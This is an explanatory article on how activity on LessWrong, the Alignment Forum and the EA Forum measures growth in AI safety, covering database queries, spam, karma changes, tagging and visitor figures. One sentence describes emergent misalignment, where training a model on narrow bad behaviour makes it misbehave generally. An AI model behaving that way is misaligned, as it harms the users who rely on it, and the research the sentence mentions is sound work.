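# LessWrong, Alignment Forum and EA Forum activity as indicators of AI safety's growth

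## The three forums and the three readings of their numbers

LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) and the AI Alignment Forum are public websites where people publish, comment on and vote on essays. All three carry a good deal of writing about AI safety, the field that works to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence, though LessWrong and the EA Forum also cover many other topics. The sites keep open records of what their users post, and their operators occasionally publish visitor figures, so these numbers are an obvious way to estimate how fast AI safety has grown. How well they measure that growth depends on what makes them rise and fall, which is partly due to how the sites began.

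### LessWrong

In November 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about how to form more accurate beliefs. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, the blog's topics drifted, and in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new community blog, LessWrong, which he seeded with the Sequences, his long run of daily essays. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* dates the founding to February 2009, while the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry on the site gives early March.

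The new site was about rationality, but AI safety was a large part of the reason for it. Yudkowsky had tried to do AI safety research directly and had made less progress than he wanted. So, by LessWrong's account, he set out to teach readers the reasoning skills he thought the research required, hoping that they would become researchers some years later and that a culture would form that could keep producing researchers without him.

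Activity on LessWrong peaked between 2011 and 2013, at over 15,000 page views a day. Then its best-known writers gradually left. Yudkowsky returned to AI research, according to LessWrong, or turned to fan fiction, according to the EA Forum. Scott Alexander, another regular, published mostly on his own blog, Slate Star Codex. Others gave their time to organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area. By 2015 the site had a fraction of its old activity, and some people declared it dead.

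In 2017 a team led by Oliver Habryka took over LessWrong. The old site ran on a modified copy of Reddit's code that was hard to maintain, so the team wrote a replacement, called Forum Magnum, and relaunched the site late that year as LessWrong 2.0. The site then had full-time developers for the first time. The team renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021 and still runs LessWrong, along with a conference campus in Berkeley.

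Lightcone is a nonprofit, and donations pay for LessWrong. In its December 2025 appeal, Lightcone wrote that LessWrong and its other projects outside the campus had used about $1.7 million of donations that year, and Habryka expected to shut down if the appeal raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone publishes many of its traffic figures in these appeals, which is a reason to treat them with some care. But in the previous year's appeal, it called such statistics a useful "sign of life" and said they came nowhere near establishing a large positive impact.

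### The EA Forum and the Alignment Forum

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Its forum opened in 2014 with posts from an earlier group blog, according to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Forum* entry. Ryan Carey set it up, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) took it over at his request in 2017.

The company that hosted the EA Forum was going to stop hosting it at the end of 2018, and CEA's developers did not know the code. They considered ready-made forum packages and building their own, but chose to copy LessWrong's new software. According to CEA's *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement*, they did so because LessWrong's team had spent a year designing for a neighbouring community with similar goals and would keep maintaining most of the code. The new EA Forum opened on November 7, 2018. For years afterwards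 the two sites ran on the same code with different settings and developers, so much of the vocabulary below applies to both.

CEA still runs the EA Forum, but with a much smaller staff. In *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), the departing head of CEA's online team wrote that staffing fell from about five full-time positions to about two in 2025 and a little over 1.5 in 2026, and that Toby Tremlett is now in charge. The EA Forum and LessWrong are also ceasing to share code. LessWrong reworked its own copy in 2025, and CEA's *EA Forum Update* (2026) announced a new codebase, to which CEA is moving the site page by page.

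The AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical researchers, launched shortly before the Effective Altruism Newsletter of November 6, 2018. The LessWrong team built it, and Lightcone now runs it. Only approved members can post there directly, and everything they post also appears on LessWrong, where outsiders can join in.

### Why AI safety writing gathered there

For years the field had few other outlets. *Timeline of AI safety* treats 2000 to 2012 as the period of the first organisations, which were few and had close ties to transhumanism, the movement to transform human beings through technology. Substantial academic and corporate work came later. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley dates from 2016, as does "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper the timeline calls a landmark. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, opened its safety research blog only in autumn 2018, the same season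 as the Alignment Forum. In 2010, someone with an argument about AI risk could find an interested audience on LessWrong but would have struggled to find one in a journal.

Lightcone Infrastructure claims that even in 2017 a newcomer could hardly learn the field from public documents, or needed more than 200 hours to do so, because so much of the knowledge passed by conversation among a few researchers around MIRI and Paul Christiano, an influential alignment theorist. It says that by 2020, 20 to 30 hours with the best LessWrong posts was enough. These estimates come from a fundraiser, but Rohin Shah of DeepMind made a similar, less enthusiastic judgement at the time. He thought the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

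The format also helped. Researchers had rough notes that no academic venue would take, and CEA hoped they would post them in return for credit and useful comments, without the work of running a blog. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said in 2021 that LessWrong had made him more willing to publish dialogues he had kept private. Christiano had his own alignment blog but published "What Failure Looks Like", one of his most influential essays, only on the Alignment Forum.

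From cases like these, Lightcone concludes that most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong appears nowhere else. It gives no count, and "high-quality" is its own judgement. The claim also doesn't show what share of the whole field's research reaches LessWrong. Anyone using forum counts to measure the field would need to know that share, and it would have to stay roughly constant from year to year.

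### Posts, votes and comments

A *post* is an article with its own page and title, and *comments* are the replies beneath it. Readers vote both up or down, which gives each a score called *karma*. Votes carry different weights, so karma doesn't equal the number of readers who voted. Under the scheme CEA announced in 2018, an ordinary vote was worth one point from a new user and two from a user with 1,000 karma. Users could hold the button down to cast a "strong" vote, worth six points at 1,000 karma and up to sixteen at the top of the scale. Each post also started with a vote from its author.

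The *frontpage* is the list of posts that a visitor sees on arrival. The old EA Forum showed the newest post first. The 2018 version ranked posts by votes and engagement as well as age, so popular posts stayed visible for longer. It also had a category called "Frontpage". According to *What's Changing With the New Forum?* (Gertler, 2018), moderators put posts about the ideas of effective altruism in Frontpage, and posts about the movement itself, or about both, in Community.

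*Tags* are topic labels, each with a page that lists the posts under it. LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* tag page, for example, shows each post's author, date, karma and number of comments.

A *quick take*, earlier called shortform, is a short informal entry. The form began as an experiment on December 30, 2017, when a LessWrong developer opened *Raemon's Shortform* (Raemon, 2017), a page for "short, sometimes-half-baked posts", and asked that others only reply. Quick takes are technically comments under one standing post, so a researcher who reports a finding in one adds a comment to the site but no new post.

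A *linkpost* points to or reproduces something published elsewhere. Gertler encouraged EA Forum users to share interesting material this way whether or not they had written it. A *crosspost* is the same text on two or more forums. The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share one database, so a single discussion appears on both sites, while a crosspost between the EA Forum and LessWrong is two separate posts, each with its own comments and karma.

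### Field growth, and three things the counts might measure

*Field growth* means an increase in the people, money and research output devoted to AI safety. These usually rise together, but not always. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, ending the FTX Future Fund, a new source of money for AI safety. Within weeks OpenAI released ChatGPT, and public interest in AI and its risks rose sharply. A count of forum activity that rose that winter was clearly not tracking funding.

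Forum counts may measure research output, community enthusiasm or reactions to news. A single total may reflect all three, but each should leave a different pattern in the counts.

If the counts measure research output, they should change with the number of papers and working researchers. They should change slowly, since projects take months and organisations take years to hire, and a quiet month for AI in the newspapers should make little difference. The operators' ambitions fit this reading. *The new Effective Altruism forum just launched* quotes CEA's opening post for the relaunched forum, which listed the infrastructure a community needs for intellectual progress, such as journals and literature reviews, and said the forum was meant to provide it.

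LessWrong's early history is hard to reconcile with using total activity as a proxy for research. The site declined from 2013 to a low point in 2016–17, while the field grew. Over the same years, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, OpenAI was founded, the Berkeley centre opened, and the foundation Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area and gave OpenAI $30 million. The field's growth also took a leading writer off the forum. According to LessWrong's history, one cause of the decline was that Yudkowsky could leave community-building for research because MIRI's support had grown. The activity figures cover the whole site, most of it about rationality, so a count of AI posts alone might have looked different.

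If the counts measure enthusiasm, new accounts and first-time posters should increase, and comments should grow at least as fast as posts, whether or not anyone is writing more papers. The counts might still be an early sign of field growth, because some newcomers go on to work in the field. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, guessed that a majority of the people who entered alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of one Yudkowsky post, "Death With Dignity". He based this on occasional conversations with new people, so it is weak evidence about the proportion, but it describes a way a forum could cause field growth as well as reflect it.

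Comments alone, however, are a poor sign of enthusiasm. *Moving on from the EA Forum*, written by someone who had spent nearly five years at CEA, describes "drama" as the strongest driver of engagement on the site and the source of its worst comment sections. A quarrel can draw many comments from longtime users who are fed up.

If the counts measure reactions to news, they should jump within days of an event and then fall back. Lightcone Infrastructure gave roughly this explanation for the 2023 peak in many of LessWrong's metrics, citing the launch of ChatGPT, an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* and his essay "List of Lethalities". Testing it requires daily or weekly figures, because a short surge and steady recruitment can produce the same annual total.

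The research and news readings are hard to tell apart when the news is itself a piece of research. Looking back on 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure noted a lot of discussion on LessWrong of emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. It attributed this discussion to high-profile research releases from leading AI laboratories. Research therefore drove the increase in posts and comments, but much of it was done elsewhere and people were using the forum to respond to it. Under both readings, activity should rise in the week of such a release. Some months later, activity should be back at its old level if the news reading is right, whereas people should be posting follow-up experiments if the research reading is right.

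## How posts, comments and users are counted

LessWrong and the EA Forum let the public query their databases, so anyone who can write a short program can download a list of posts and count them by week. But the total depends on many small choices about which records to fetch and which to discard, and careful people choose differently. Visitor figures come from separate software that logs site visits, and they are subject to different errors.

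### From the database to a table

The public interface uses GraphQL, a language for requesting particular fields from a database. *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* explains how to write a query. An analyst names a type of record, such as posts or comments, picks a "view", a preset that fixes which records come back and in what order, and lists the fields to return. For a post, these include the title, author, date, karma, number of votes and number of comments. If the analyst picks no view, the server applies a default one. The server doesn't accept custom filters in place of views, so some requests are impossible, such as one for the users who earned the most karma in the past few days. For those, the analyst has to download everything and filter it on their own computer.

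Presets can leave out records without warning. The tutorial's sample query for top posts on the EA Forum includes a line that, as far as its author could tell, made the server return "meta" posts (those about the community itself) along with the rest. Without that line, the query might have returned a lower total.

The servers also limit what a request can return. LessWrong now offers a simpler interface for AI agents, which returns at most 100 items per list. On the main interface, a user found that requests for old comments could not skip past the newest 2,000 or so, which covered only a few weeks. The developers said large skips can make the database very slow, and added a way to request comments between two dates. A full download therefore has to fetch the archive in parts.

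Dates need checking too. Under *Database dumps of the EA Forum*, a user who had shared code for collecting comments warned that its date column held the post's date, not the comment's. In a chart based on that column, a 2024 reply to a 2019 post would count towards 2019, so old years would look busier than they were and recent ones quieter. Another user, who downloaded every EA Forum post in July 2023, found one dated 1972. That user started the charts in September 2014, because the earlier data had a gap, and left out July 2023, which had only one week of data, so that the incomplete month wouldn't look like a sharp drop in activity.

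The EA Forum opened in 2014 but includes older posts. A user who counted its posts in 2019 found one from 2011, seven from 2012 and 66 from 2013. A growth rate calculated from those years would be very high but meaningless.

### Why two charts of LessWrong differed

In 2018 Said Achmiz, who helps to run GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, published charts of the site's posts per month and comments per post, along with his data. A member of the LessWrong team replied that the charts looked somewhat different from the team's own and suggested some reasons. Achmiz's data included posts from 2008, before LessWrong existed, which presumably came from Overcoming Bias. One side had grouped posts by week and the other by month, which would change the shape of the line even if the posts were identical. The team had also removed spam from its data, although the team member thought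 Achmiz shouldn't have received that spam anyway. They never established what caused the difference. The team member concluded that the charts roughly agreed, and Achmiz later replaced his data to correct small retrieval errors.

One reader thought people seeking attention were keeping the number of posts up, and that comments per post, which were slowly falling, were a better sign of the site's health. The team member answered that the median number of comments per post seemed to have risen a little since the 2017 relaunch, while the mean had probably stayed about the same because Scott Alexander, whose posts drew huge numbers of comments, had moved to his own blog. Both claims can be true, because the mean can fall when the author of a few very large threads leaves, even if the typical post is getting more replies.

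Another long-time reader was puzzled that posts on AI alignment got so few comments compared with the decision theory posts of the early years, since the reader thought far more people must now be interested in alignment. If the reader is right, comments per post can fall while the field grows.

Achmiz's list of the 100 most prolific authors can include the same person twice because the database counts accounts. A reader pointed out that two of the names on it were his.

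### Spam, deletions and karma thresholds

Spam has a much larger effect on user counts. In 2019 an EA Forum user counted 1,176 new accounts from 2018 and 2,806 from 2019, with months of the year still to go. But the site had already banned 1,750 of the 2019 accounts and 21 of the 2018 accounts, and another 652 of the 2019 accounts had never posted or commented. The number of new users who had written something and had karma of zero or more rose only from 366 to 382. The count itself had to be corrected because its first version skipped every user whose karma field was empty.

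According to the EA Forum's user manual, deactivating an account hides the profile and can be reversed, while deleting an account permanently removes the user's personal data. A download of forum data includes only what still exists when it is made. Older posts have had more time to disappear, so a chart drawn today will tend to understate activity in the early years and overstate growth. No one seems to have measured the size of this effect.

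Analysts often count only posts above some karma score, to leave out trivial ones. CEA (2025), for example, reported that an event to encourage unfinished posts had produced more posts with over 50 karma than the previous time. Such counts are comparable over time only if the same votes add the same karma, which changed on LessWrong when it adopted a new voting system. The system changed how authors' votes on their own posts counted and gave the average vote more weight, and the team member who answered Achmiz attributed the rise in karma on the team's own charts mostly to the resulting inflation. A threshold of 50 would let through more posts after the change, even if the same readers liked the same posts.

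Counting votes instead of karma avoids some of this, as the team member suggested, but the vote field doesn't separate upvotes from downvotes. The EA Forum also counted reactions to comments as votes until 2025, so a comment with one point could show three votes. CEA stopped this because users assumed people had downvoted them.

### Crossposts and quick takes

Every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, so adding the two sites' totals counts those posts twice. Only some posts appear on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, so the analyst has to match the two lists by author and title. This will miss crossposts whose authors changed the title or use different names on the two sites.

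A count of posts leaves out quick takes, but it may include some of the standing posts that hold them, which nobody wrote. The software creates a user's standing post automatically when they write their first quick take, according to *Shortform Beta Launch*, which introduced the official feature on LessWrong in 2019. It marks both the standing posts and the quick takes with a "shortform" flag, which an analyst can use to separate them from ordinary posts and comments. The EA Forum works in much the same way. For example, the quick takes of Will Aldred, one of its users, appear under a "special post" where only Aldred can start a thread.

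When writers move from posts to quick takes, the number of posts falls even if they write just as much. This may have happened on LessWrong in 2025. One reader quoted by Lightcone Infrastructure thought that most of the interesting discussion in September was in quick takes and had moved back to posts by late autumn. If so, part of that autumn's increase in posts came from writers switching back from quick takes.

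### The EA Forum in 2023

On 6 May 2024, the user who had downloaded the EA Forum's posts in July 2023 fetched every post in the Forum's history and kept those from 2023, to study that year alone. They then fetched the comments on those posts and kept the ones written in 2023. As described, this method leaves out comments made in 2023 on older posts. It also leaves out the quick takes of anyone whose standing post for them dated from before 2023, which would include many long-time users.

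The chart showed posts and comments as a 21-day rolling mean, which replaces each day's figure with the average over three weeks. This smooths out weekend changes, but a one-day jump appears as a small rise lasting three weeks. The analyst then divided each line by its value at the start of the year, so both began at 1.0.

Each line on the chart measured change since January. Comments had fallen further than posts, so their line was lower almost every day, even though there were always many more comments than posts (about seven times as many, according to a footnote). One reader found this confusing.

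The starting point of a chart also affects the apparent trend. The analyst warned that January and February 2023 were very unusual because the Forum was full of arguments about the FTX collapse and other scandals, so almost any later level of activity would look like a decline. Comments had settled by around May, and a chart starting then would have shown a fairly level line with occasional bursts. A Forum developer suggested adjusting for the dip that often comes with the winter holidays, but admitted that the Forum's own team doesn't do this.

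The analysis also found that most users wrote only a few posts or comments in the year, while a small number wrote so many that the analyst had to use a logarithmic scale to fit everyone on one chart. The analyst called a power law a good first approximation, meaning that each time the number of contributions doubles, the number of users who reach it falls by a constant factor. Other skewed distributions look much the same on such a chart, so the power law is better read as a description of how unequal participation is than as an exact formula. More users commented than posted. Among the most active users, average karma per contribution settled between 10 and 20.

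When participation is this uneven, a few people can change a site's total by starting or stopping writing, so the total is a poor measure of how many people are interested. Some of the busiest accounts belong to organisations or bots. EA Japan made the most posts in 2023, EA Italy was third, and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, was also in the top ten. Among the busiest accounts, SummaryBot, which posts machine-written summaries as comments, had the largest increase in activity in the second half of the year.

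### Visitors, bots and chatbots

Web analytics software measures reading by logging visits. A *page view* is one load of a page, and a *session* is one visit, which may include many page views. A *unique user* is in practice a browser or a device, so someone who reads LessWrong on a phone and a laptop usually counts as two.

Google Analytics, which LessWrong uses to measure traffic, recorded almost twice as many users in 2025 as in earlier years and about 65% more sessions and page views. In a footnote to these figures, Lightcone Infrastructure warns that AI agents that browse the web by themselves have made the service much less reliable for measuring traffic, and that the figures probably overstate the increase by about a factor of two. Halving the increases gives a rise of about 50% in users and a third in sessions and page views. This correction is an estimate, and other totals in the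 same appeal don't fit it well. The appeal gives 4.2 million unique users and 22 million page views for 2025, against about 3 million and 20 million in an estimate carried over from the year before, a rise of 40% in users but only 10% in page views. Rounding and different cut-off dates may account for some of the gap.

Chatbots also seem to direct hundreds to thousands of people to LessWrong every day, according to Lightcone, recommending it as one of the best places to talk about AI. At 1,000 a day, this would be 365,000 visits a year. Unlike the bots, these visitors are real readers, but their number depends on how many people use chatbots and which sites the chatbots recommend, so it could rise steeply without any change in the number of people who work on AI safety.

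Bots that only read affect database counts less than visitor figures, since reading adds no posts or comments. Machine-written text can inflate database counts more, especially if an analyst includes submissions that moderators rejected. The EA Forum has a separate address for bots, which should keep some automated traffic out of its visitor figures, but an agent that uses an ordinary browser is hard to tell from a person.

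### Active users and engagement hours

Unique users include everyone who followed a single link and never came back. Lightcone Infrastructure estimated that LessWrong had between 3,000 and 30,000 active users by the usual standards of social networks, at a time when it had about 3 million unique users. "Users" could mean either count, though they differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000 and may grow at different rates.

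In a 2025 update on the EA Forum, CEA charted monthly active users and wrote that usage had been stable since January after falling throughout 2024. In the discussion that June, a reader argued that engagement hours were a better measure because they reflect both the number of users and the time each spends on the site. Engagement hours had also been stable, at around 240 a day over about six months.

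The monthly active user count includes each person once, whether they read one post or visit every day. Total hours account for this difference but don't show how many people are reading. The Forum would reach 240 hours a day if 240 people each read for an hour, or if 2,880 people each read for five minutes. Both figures are needed to tell whether a community is growing or its existing members are reading more.

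The same reader used the hours to estimate the Forum's cost per hour of engagement. CEA's online team had a budget of about $1.3 million and six staff, and the equivalent of 2.5 of them worked on the Forum, so the reader put its cost at about $1,480 a day, or $6.17 per hour of engagement. The reader doubted that users would pay this much and concluded that CEA should spend less on the Forum. Another user objected that the Forum's value lay in the good that readers went on to do, and estimated the benefit in their own case at $400 or more per hour. That user also thought that the Forum's software probably didn't count time spent writing posts elsewhere, such as in a Google Doc.

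Engagement hours may mostly measure reading. If a researcher spends two weeks on a post that takes ten minutes to read, only the readers' minutes would count. Hours could therefore rise or fall without any change in how much research people write up for the Forum.

Total hours also depend heavily on individual successes. Lightcone built the website for AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI. The site had 745,423 engagement hours in 2025 by the time of the December appeal, more than three times an earlier estimate of 12 million minutes (200,000 hours) a year for all of LessWrong.

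### Authors, posts per author and the Inkhaven residency

For any period, the number of posts is the product of two others:

posts = authors × posts per author

The equation is true by definition, but it separates two kinds of growth. The number of authors should rise if a forum is attracting new people, and posts per author should rise if its regulars are writing more. Counting authors also requires a rule for posts with several authors. The 2023 download of the EA Forum, for example, credited only the first author of each post, which leaves out people who appear only as co-authors.

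Suppose a forum goes from 400 posts by 250 authors to 600 posts by 300 authors. The number of authors has grown by 20%, and posts per author have grown by 25%, from 1.6 to 2.0. Multiplying the two gives the 50% growth in posts (1.20 × 1.25 = 1.50). Natural logarithms turn this product into a sum, 0.182 + 0.223 = 0.405, which allows an exact split. The increase in authors accounts for about 45% of the growth, and the increase in posts per author accounts for the other 55%.

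Post totals can rise substantially when authors post more often. In November 2025, the 41 writers at Inkhaven, a residency at Lightcone's Berkeley campus, each had to publish a blog post every day. Many published elsewhere, but Lightcone Infrastructure counted about 212 posts by Inkhaven authors among the 748 on LessWrong that month. The Inkhaven posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for other posts. (Lightcone's text misprints the year as 2026.) The total karma in the table below is the number of posts multiplied by their mean karma.

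| LessWrong posts, November 2025 | Posts | Mean karma | Total karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Inkhaven authors | 212 | 50 | 10,600 |
| By everyone else | 536 | 27.8 | about 14,900 |
| All | 748 | 34.1 | about 25,500 |

Excluding the Inkhaven residency cuts the number of posts by 28% and the mean karma from 34.1 to 27.8. Inkhaven authors also wrote 11 of the month's 20 highest-karma posts. Lightcone concludes that an Inkhaven post was about twice as likely as another post to reach the top 20, but the ratio is about three by its own counts, since 11 of 212 Inkhaven posts got there and only 9 of the other 536 did.

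Lightcone concludes that the Inkhaven posts were probably better than average, though many of the writers already had a following. *Metric Haven quick stats on how Inkhaven impacted LessWrong* (2025) reports that LessWrong's own team wrote 21% of the Inkhaven words on the site, and that median karma for non-Inkhaven posts fell from 16 to 13. That drop could happen if readers spread a similar number of votes over many more posts. If so, the 27.8 in the table is lower than it would have been without the residency, and removing the Inkhaven posts doesn't remove all of Inkhaven's effect. One reader was "extremely glad" when the volume of posts dropped again, and another thought about unsubscribing from several participants because of the quality.

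*Metric Haven quick stats* counted 749 posts for the month, one more than Lightcone did. That was up 57% from 477, presumably the October total. Total words rose by only 45%, so the average post became shorter. Subtracting the 212 Inkhaven posts from Lightcone's total leaves 536, which is 12% more than 477. Everyone else's output may have grown by more than 12%, because the 477 posts include whatever the Inkhaven authors wrote before the residency. But *Metric Haven quick stats* also identified three "copycats", who wrote daily without being part of the programme. If Lightcone left them out of its 212 and each posted every day, the rest of the site wrote only about 446 posts, fewer than the month before. The public figures therefore don't show whether LessWrong was growing or shrinking apart from the residency.

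The figures indicate that Inkhaven raised LessWrong's monthly post count mainly by increasing the number of posts per author. *Metric Haven quick stats* attributed the increase to 24 people, of whom 21 were officially involved in Inkhaven and three were copycats. Neither source gives the total number of authors, but if 300 people had posted the month before, all 24 were new and nobody else came or went, the number of authors would have risen by 8% and posts per author by about 45%. On a logarithmic split, more than four-fifths of the increase would then have come from people writing more often. Someone who saw only the monthly total could easily have mistaken the increase for a wave of new interest in LessWrong.

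## How posts are sorted into AI safety and other topics

Most analysts use the sites' own tags to decide which posts are about AI safety, so their counts depend on who applied the tags and how broadly those people understood them.

### Who applies the tags

On LessWrong, any user can tag any post. According to LessWrong's *tagging faq*, applying a tag is a vote that it is relevant to the post, and removing it is a vote against. The post has the tag if the votes add up to more than zero. A user's tag vote carries the same weight as their karma vote, so one high-karma user can outvote several newcomers. The LessWrong team reviews new tags and can overrule the voters.

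Six of the tags are *core tags*, broad labels that together are meant to cover the whole site: Rationality, AI, World Modeling, World Optimization, Community and Practical. Moderators make sure that almost every post has at least one. LessWrong advises users not to bother applying narrower tags to posts that touch on the topic only in passing, or to poor posts about it. When a longtime user complained that people applied tags too inconsistently for them to be useful, a member of the LessWrong team answered that tags were there to help readers find good posts, which doesn't require tagging every post. Counting the posts under a narrow tag, such as one for a branch of alignment research, will therefore give too low a number.

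*LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)* announced in January 2023 that an LLM had started tagging new posts through an account called TagWrong. Before that, a post could wait hours for a moderator to tag it. The public log of the AI tag shows TagWrong's decisions alongside those of human users.

The EA Forum was stricter when it introduced tags. Users could choose from a list, but only moderators could add to it, because the moderators didn't want separate tags for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "AI risk". The Forum got both "AI safety" and "AI risk" anyway. The user who downloaded its posts in July 2023 found that "AI risk" had peaked in mid-2022 and that "AI safety" had then replaced it, but couldn't explain why. Counting only "AI safety" would have shown faster growth than combining the two.

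The EA Forum's draft guidelines also set a low bar for tagging. A tag fits if the post or its comments discuss the topic substantively, which very roughly means that the topic is the main focus of at least one paragraph or about five sentences. A post about careers could therefore get an AI safety tag because of a discussion about AI in its comments.

The average number of topic tags on an EA Forum post also rose, from 1.6 in September 2014 to 3.9 in June 2023, according to the July 2023 download. This increase would raise the number of posts under a typical tag even if people wrote about the same things as before.

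### What the AI tag covers

LessWrong's AI tag is for "anything related to AI and ML" (machine learning), including technical alignment, governance and forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. The tag's page, which the AI Alignment Forum shares, puts more emphasis on safety, defining the alignment problem and listing terms such as "superintelligence" and "AI governance". But the tag doesn't separate safety research from news about a new model, personal reactions to it or advice on using a chatbot.

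LessWrong's *AI* tag covers more than safety research. Within about two days, its log recorded a paper on dictionary learning, a technique for breaking down a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, and a post about ChatGPT's imitations of Coleridge's poem "Kubla Khan". The paper is safety research by most definitions and the post is not, but both are included in the tag's post count.

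A count of AI posts is therefore higher than a count of AI safety posts, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. The fraction of AI posts that are safety research probably changes from year to year, which distorts growth rates. Posts about news can multiply much faster than research, so in a year with many new models, the AI tag is likely to grow faster than the research it includes.

The AI tag also misses some AI posts. In 2022 a reader who had hidden all AI posts still saw some that carried only the "ML" tag and others that nobody had tagged yet. LessWrong also warns that people often apply a tag based on its name without reading the description, so its meaning can drift over time. "AI" is such a broad name that drift would be hard to notice.

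### LessWrong's tally of October 2022

The best-known count of posts by topic is in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (Raemon, 2022). Raemon, a LessWrong developer, plotted the number of posts under each core tag in each month of the previous couple of years. The chart excluded only posts with negative karma.

In 2021 no core tag accounted for more than 30% of posts. The number of AI posts rose steeply from April 2022, after alarming essays and new AI models appeared that spring, while the numbers for most other tags stayed about the same. Raemon wrote that the frontpage was almost entirely about AI much of the time. The AI share was even higher among posts that met a stricter karma threshold, so the increase did not come only from unpopular posts.

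Raemon gave no figure for the AI share after April. A commenter who had looked at six months of posts put it at about 25%. That is hard to reconcile with AI having come to dominate the site, since its share had been as high as 30% the year before. The commenter didn't explain how they decided which posts were "related to AI". They may have used a narrower definition than the core tag, or counted events and other posts that Raemon's chart treated differently. Two people could disagree this much about the same site in the same year because neither the definition of the topic nor the set of posts to count was fixed.

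The increase in AI posts may also have improved the tagging. One reader who disliked AI posts wrote that they would tag the ones in the list of latest posts, then refresh the page to hide them. Readers had less reason to do this in 2021, when there were fewer AI posts. If some AI posts from 2021 never got the tag, the chart overstates the rise, although moderators' checks on core tags should have kept this effect small.

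An alignment researcher commented that many of the AI posts came from newcomers to the field or people thinking about joining it. This fits enthusiasm better than research as an explanation for the extra posts. The researcher didn't mind, because newcomers need somewhere to post and get answers. Another commenter, who had begun full-time safety work as an undergraduate six months earlier, had posted about AI safety six times since then, compared with once in the previous four years, and attributed the change to new funding and internships. In a case like this, the extra posts do reflect field growth, but the number of posts rose far more than the number of people.

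### Share and absolute count

An analyst can report the number of AI posts or their share of all posts, and the two don't always rise and fall together. The table shows made-up figures for an invented forum.

| Invented example | All posts | AI safety posts | AI safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Year 2 | 250 | 100 | 40% |
| Year 3 | 800 | 200 | 25% |

Between years 1 and 2, AI safety's share of posts rises from 25% to 40% because people write less about other topics, while the number of AI safety posts stays the same. Between years 1 and 3, the number of AI safety posts doubles, but so does the number of other posts, so the share is 25% in both years. Someone who saw only the shares would conclude that interest in AI safety had risen and then fallen back.

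LessWrong in 2022 was a simpler case, because Raemon plotted counts and the other topics stayed level. When other topics stay level, the number of AI posts grows faster than their share of the total. For example, if each post had one topic and AI went from 30% to 50% of the total, the number of AI posts would grow by a factor of 2.3, from three for every seven other posts to seven for every seven.

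### Topic tallies on the EA Forum

One EA Forum user downloaded all of the site's posts and used the Forum's own tag groups to sort them into cause areas, the broad problems that effective altruists work on. AI, animal welfare and catastrophic risks each had roughly the same number of posts over the Forum's history, and global development had about half as many. Far more posts were about effective altruism itself than about any one cause. The mix changed little from year to year, apart from a slight rise in AI and a peak in animal welfare in 2018–19. The user thought most of this variation could be noise.

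These comparisons were mostly of shares, and the Forum grew very quickly in those years. If AI's share held steady, the number of AI posts must have risen about as fast as the site did. The tally therefore doesn't show that interest in AI was flat.

Commenters also pointed out that much of the discussion of AI safety happens elsewhere, most obviously on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so the EA Forum is a poor guide to how much effective altruists care about it. One reader objected that biosecurity and nuclear war came under "catastrophic risks" when they would fit just as well under long-term risks, and said that merging the two groups would make work on existential risk look much larger. The user agreed, but noted that a post can belong to several categories, so anyone merging them has to avoid counting it twice.

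The user downloaded the data in July 2023 to test a story about "waves", in which effective altruism began with global health and later abandoned it for longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. The user looked at the 50 most common of about 950 topics, which covered 92% of posts but only 56% of all the tags applied. If the story were right, posts about global health would be concentrated in earlier years than posts about longtermism, but the Longtermism tag reached half of its total before the global health tag did, and the share of posts about global health had slowly risen. AI safety was the only topic with a clear rise, but that rise began around autumn 2021, too late to be the second wave that people had been describing since at least 2015.

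This is decent evidence against a simple version of the story, but the way posts are tagged weakens it. Many early posts have no tags, and later posts have more tags each, so the share of almost any topic will tend to rise. This could partly explain the slow increase in global health. AI safety rose well above the other common topics, which more generous tagging alone wouldn't explain. A commenter also argued that the most involved members had always cared about both global health and long-term risks, and that surveys of what effective altruists prioritise and where they donate would show the shift more clearly.

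The same user's analysis of 2023, *EA EDA* (2024), found that AI safety was the most frequent topic from March onwards and for the year as a whole. But it ranked third by both comments and total karma on posts, behind two topics about the movement itself, Community and Building Effective Altruism. The user suspected that AI also attracts posts because it's easy to offer an opinion about it from first principles, whereas few people can comment on the statistics of a nutrition trial.

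The year also illustrates the problem with shares. Animal welfare rose from 7.9% of posts to 13.9%, and global health from 9.9% to 14.7%, while the total number of posts fell. A 43% fall in the total would explain the rise in animal welfare's share without any change in its number of posts, and a 33% fall would do the same for global health. The published figures don't include the monthly totals needed to check. The user wondered whether these topics were recovering after scandals and AI had crowded them out, or getting a temporary boost from the season when people choose their donations.

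### Tagging by hand and by language model

An LLM can read every post soon after it appears and work through a backlog without slowing down. An analyst could also have it apply a narrower criterion than the AI tag, such as whether a post reports new safety research, to the whole archive. That would apply one definition to every year, which volunteers who tagged posts at different times can't do.

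LessWrong's automatic tagger, TagWrong, took over part of the tagging from moderators in January 2023, so differences between the 2022 and 2023 counts may partly reflect the change in who applied the tags. If TagWrong applied the AI tag a little more readily than moderators did, the count would have risen at that point, just after the release of ChatGPT, when people expected a rise anyway.

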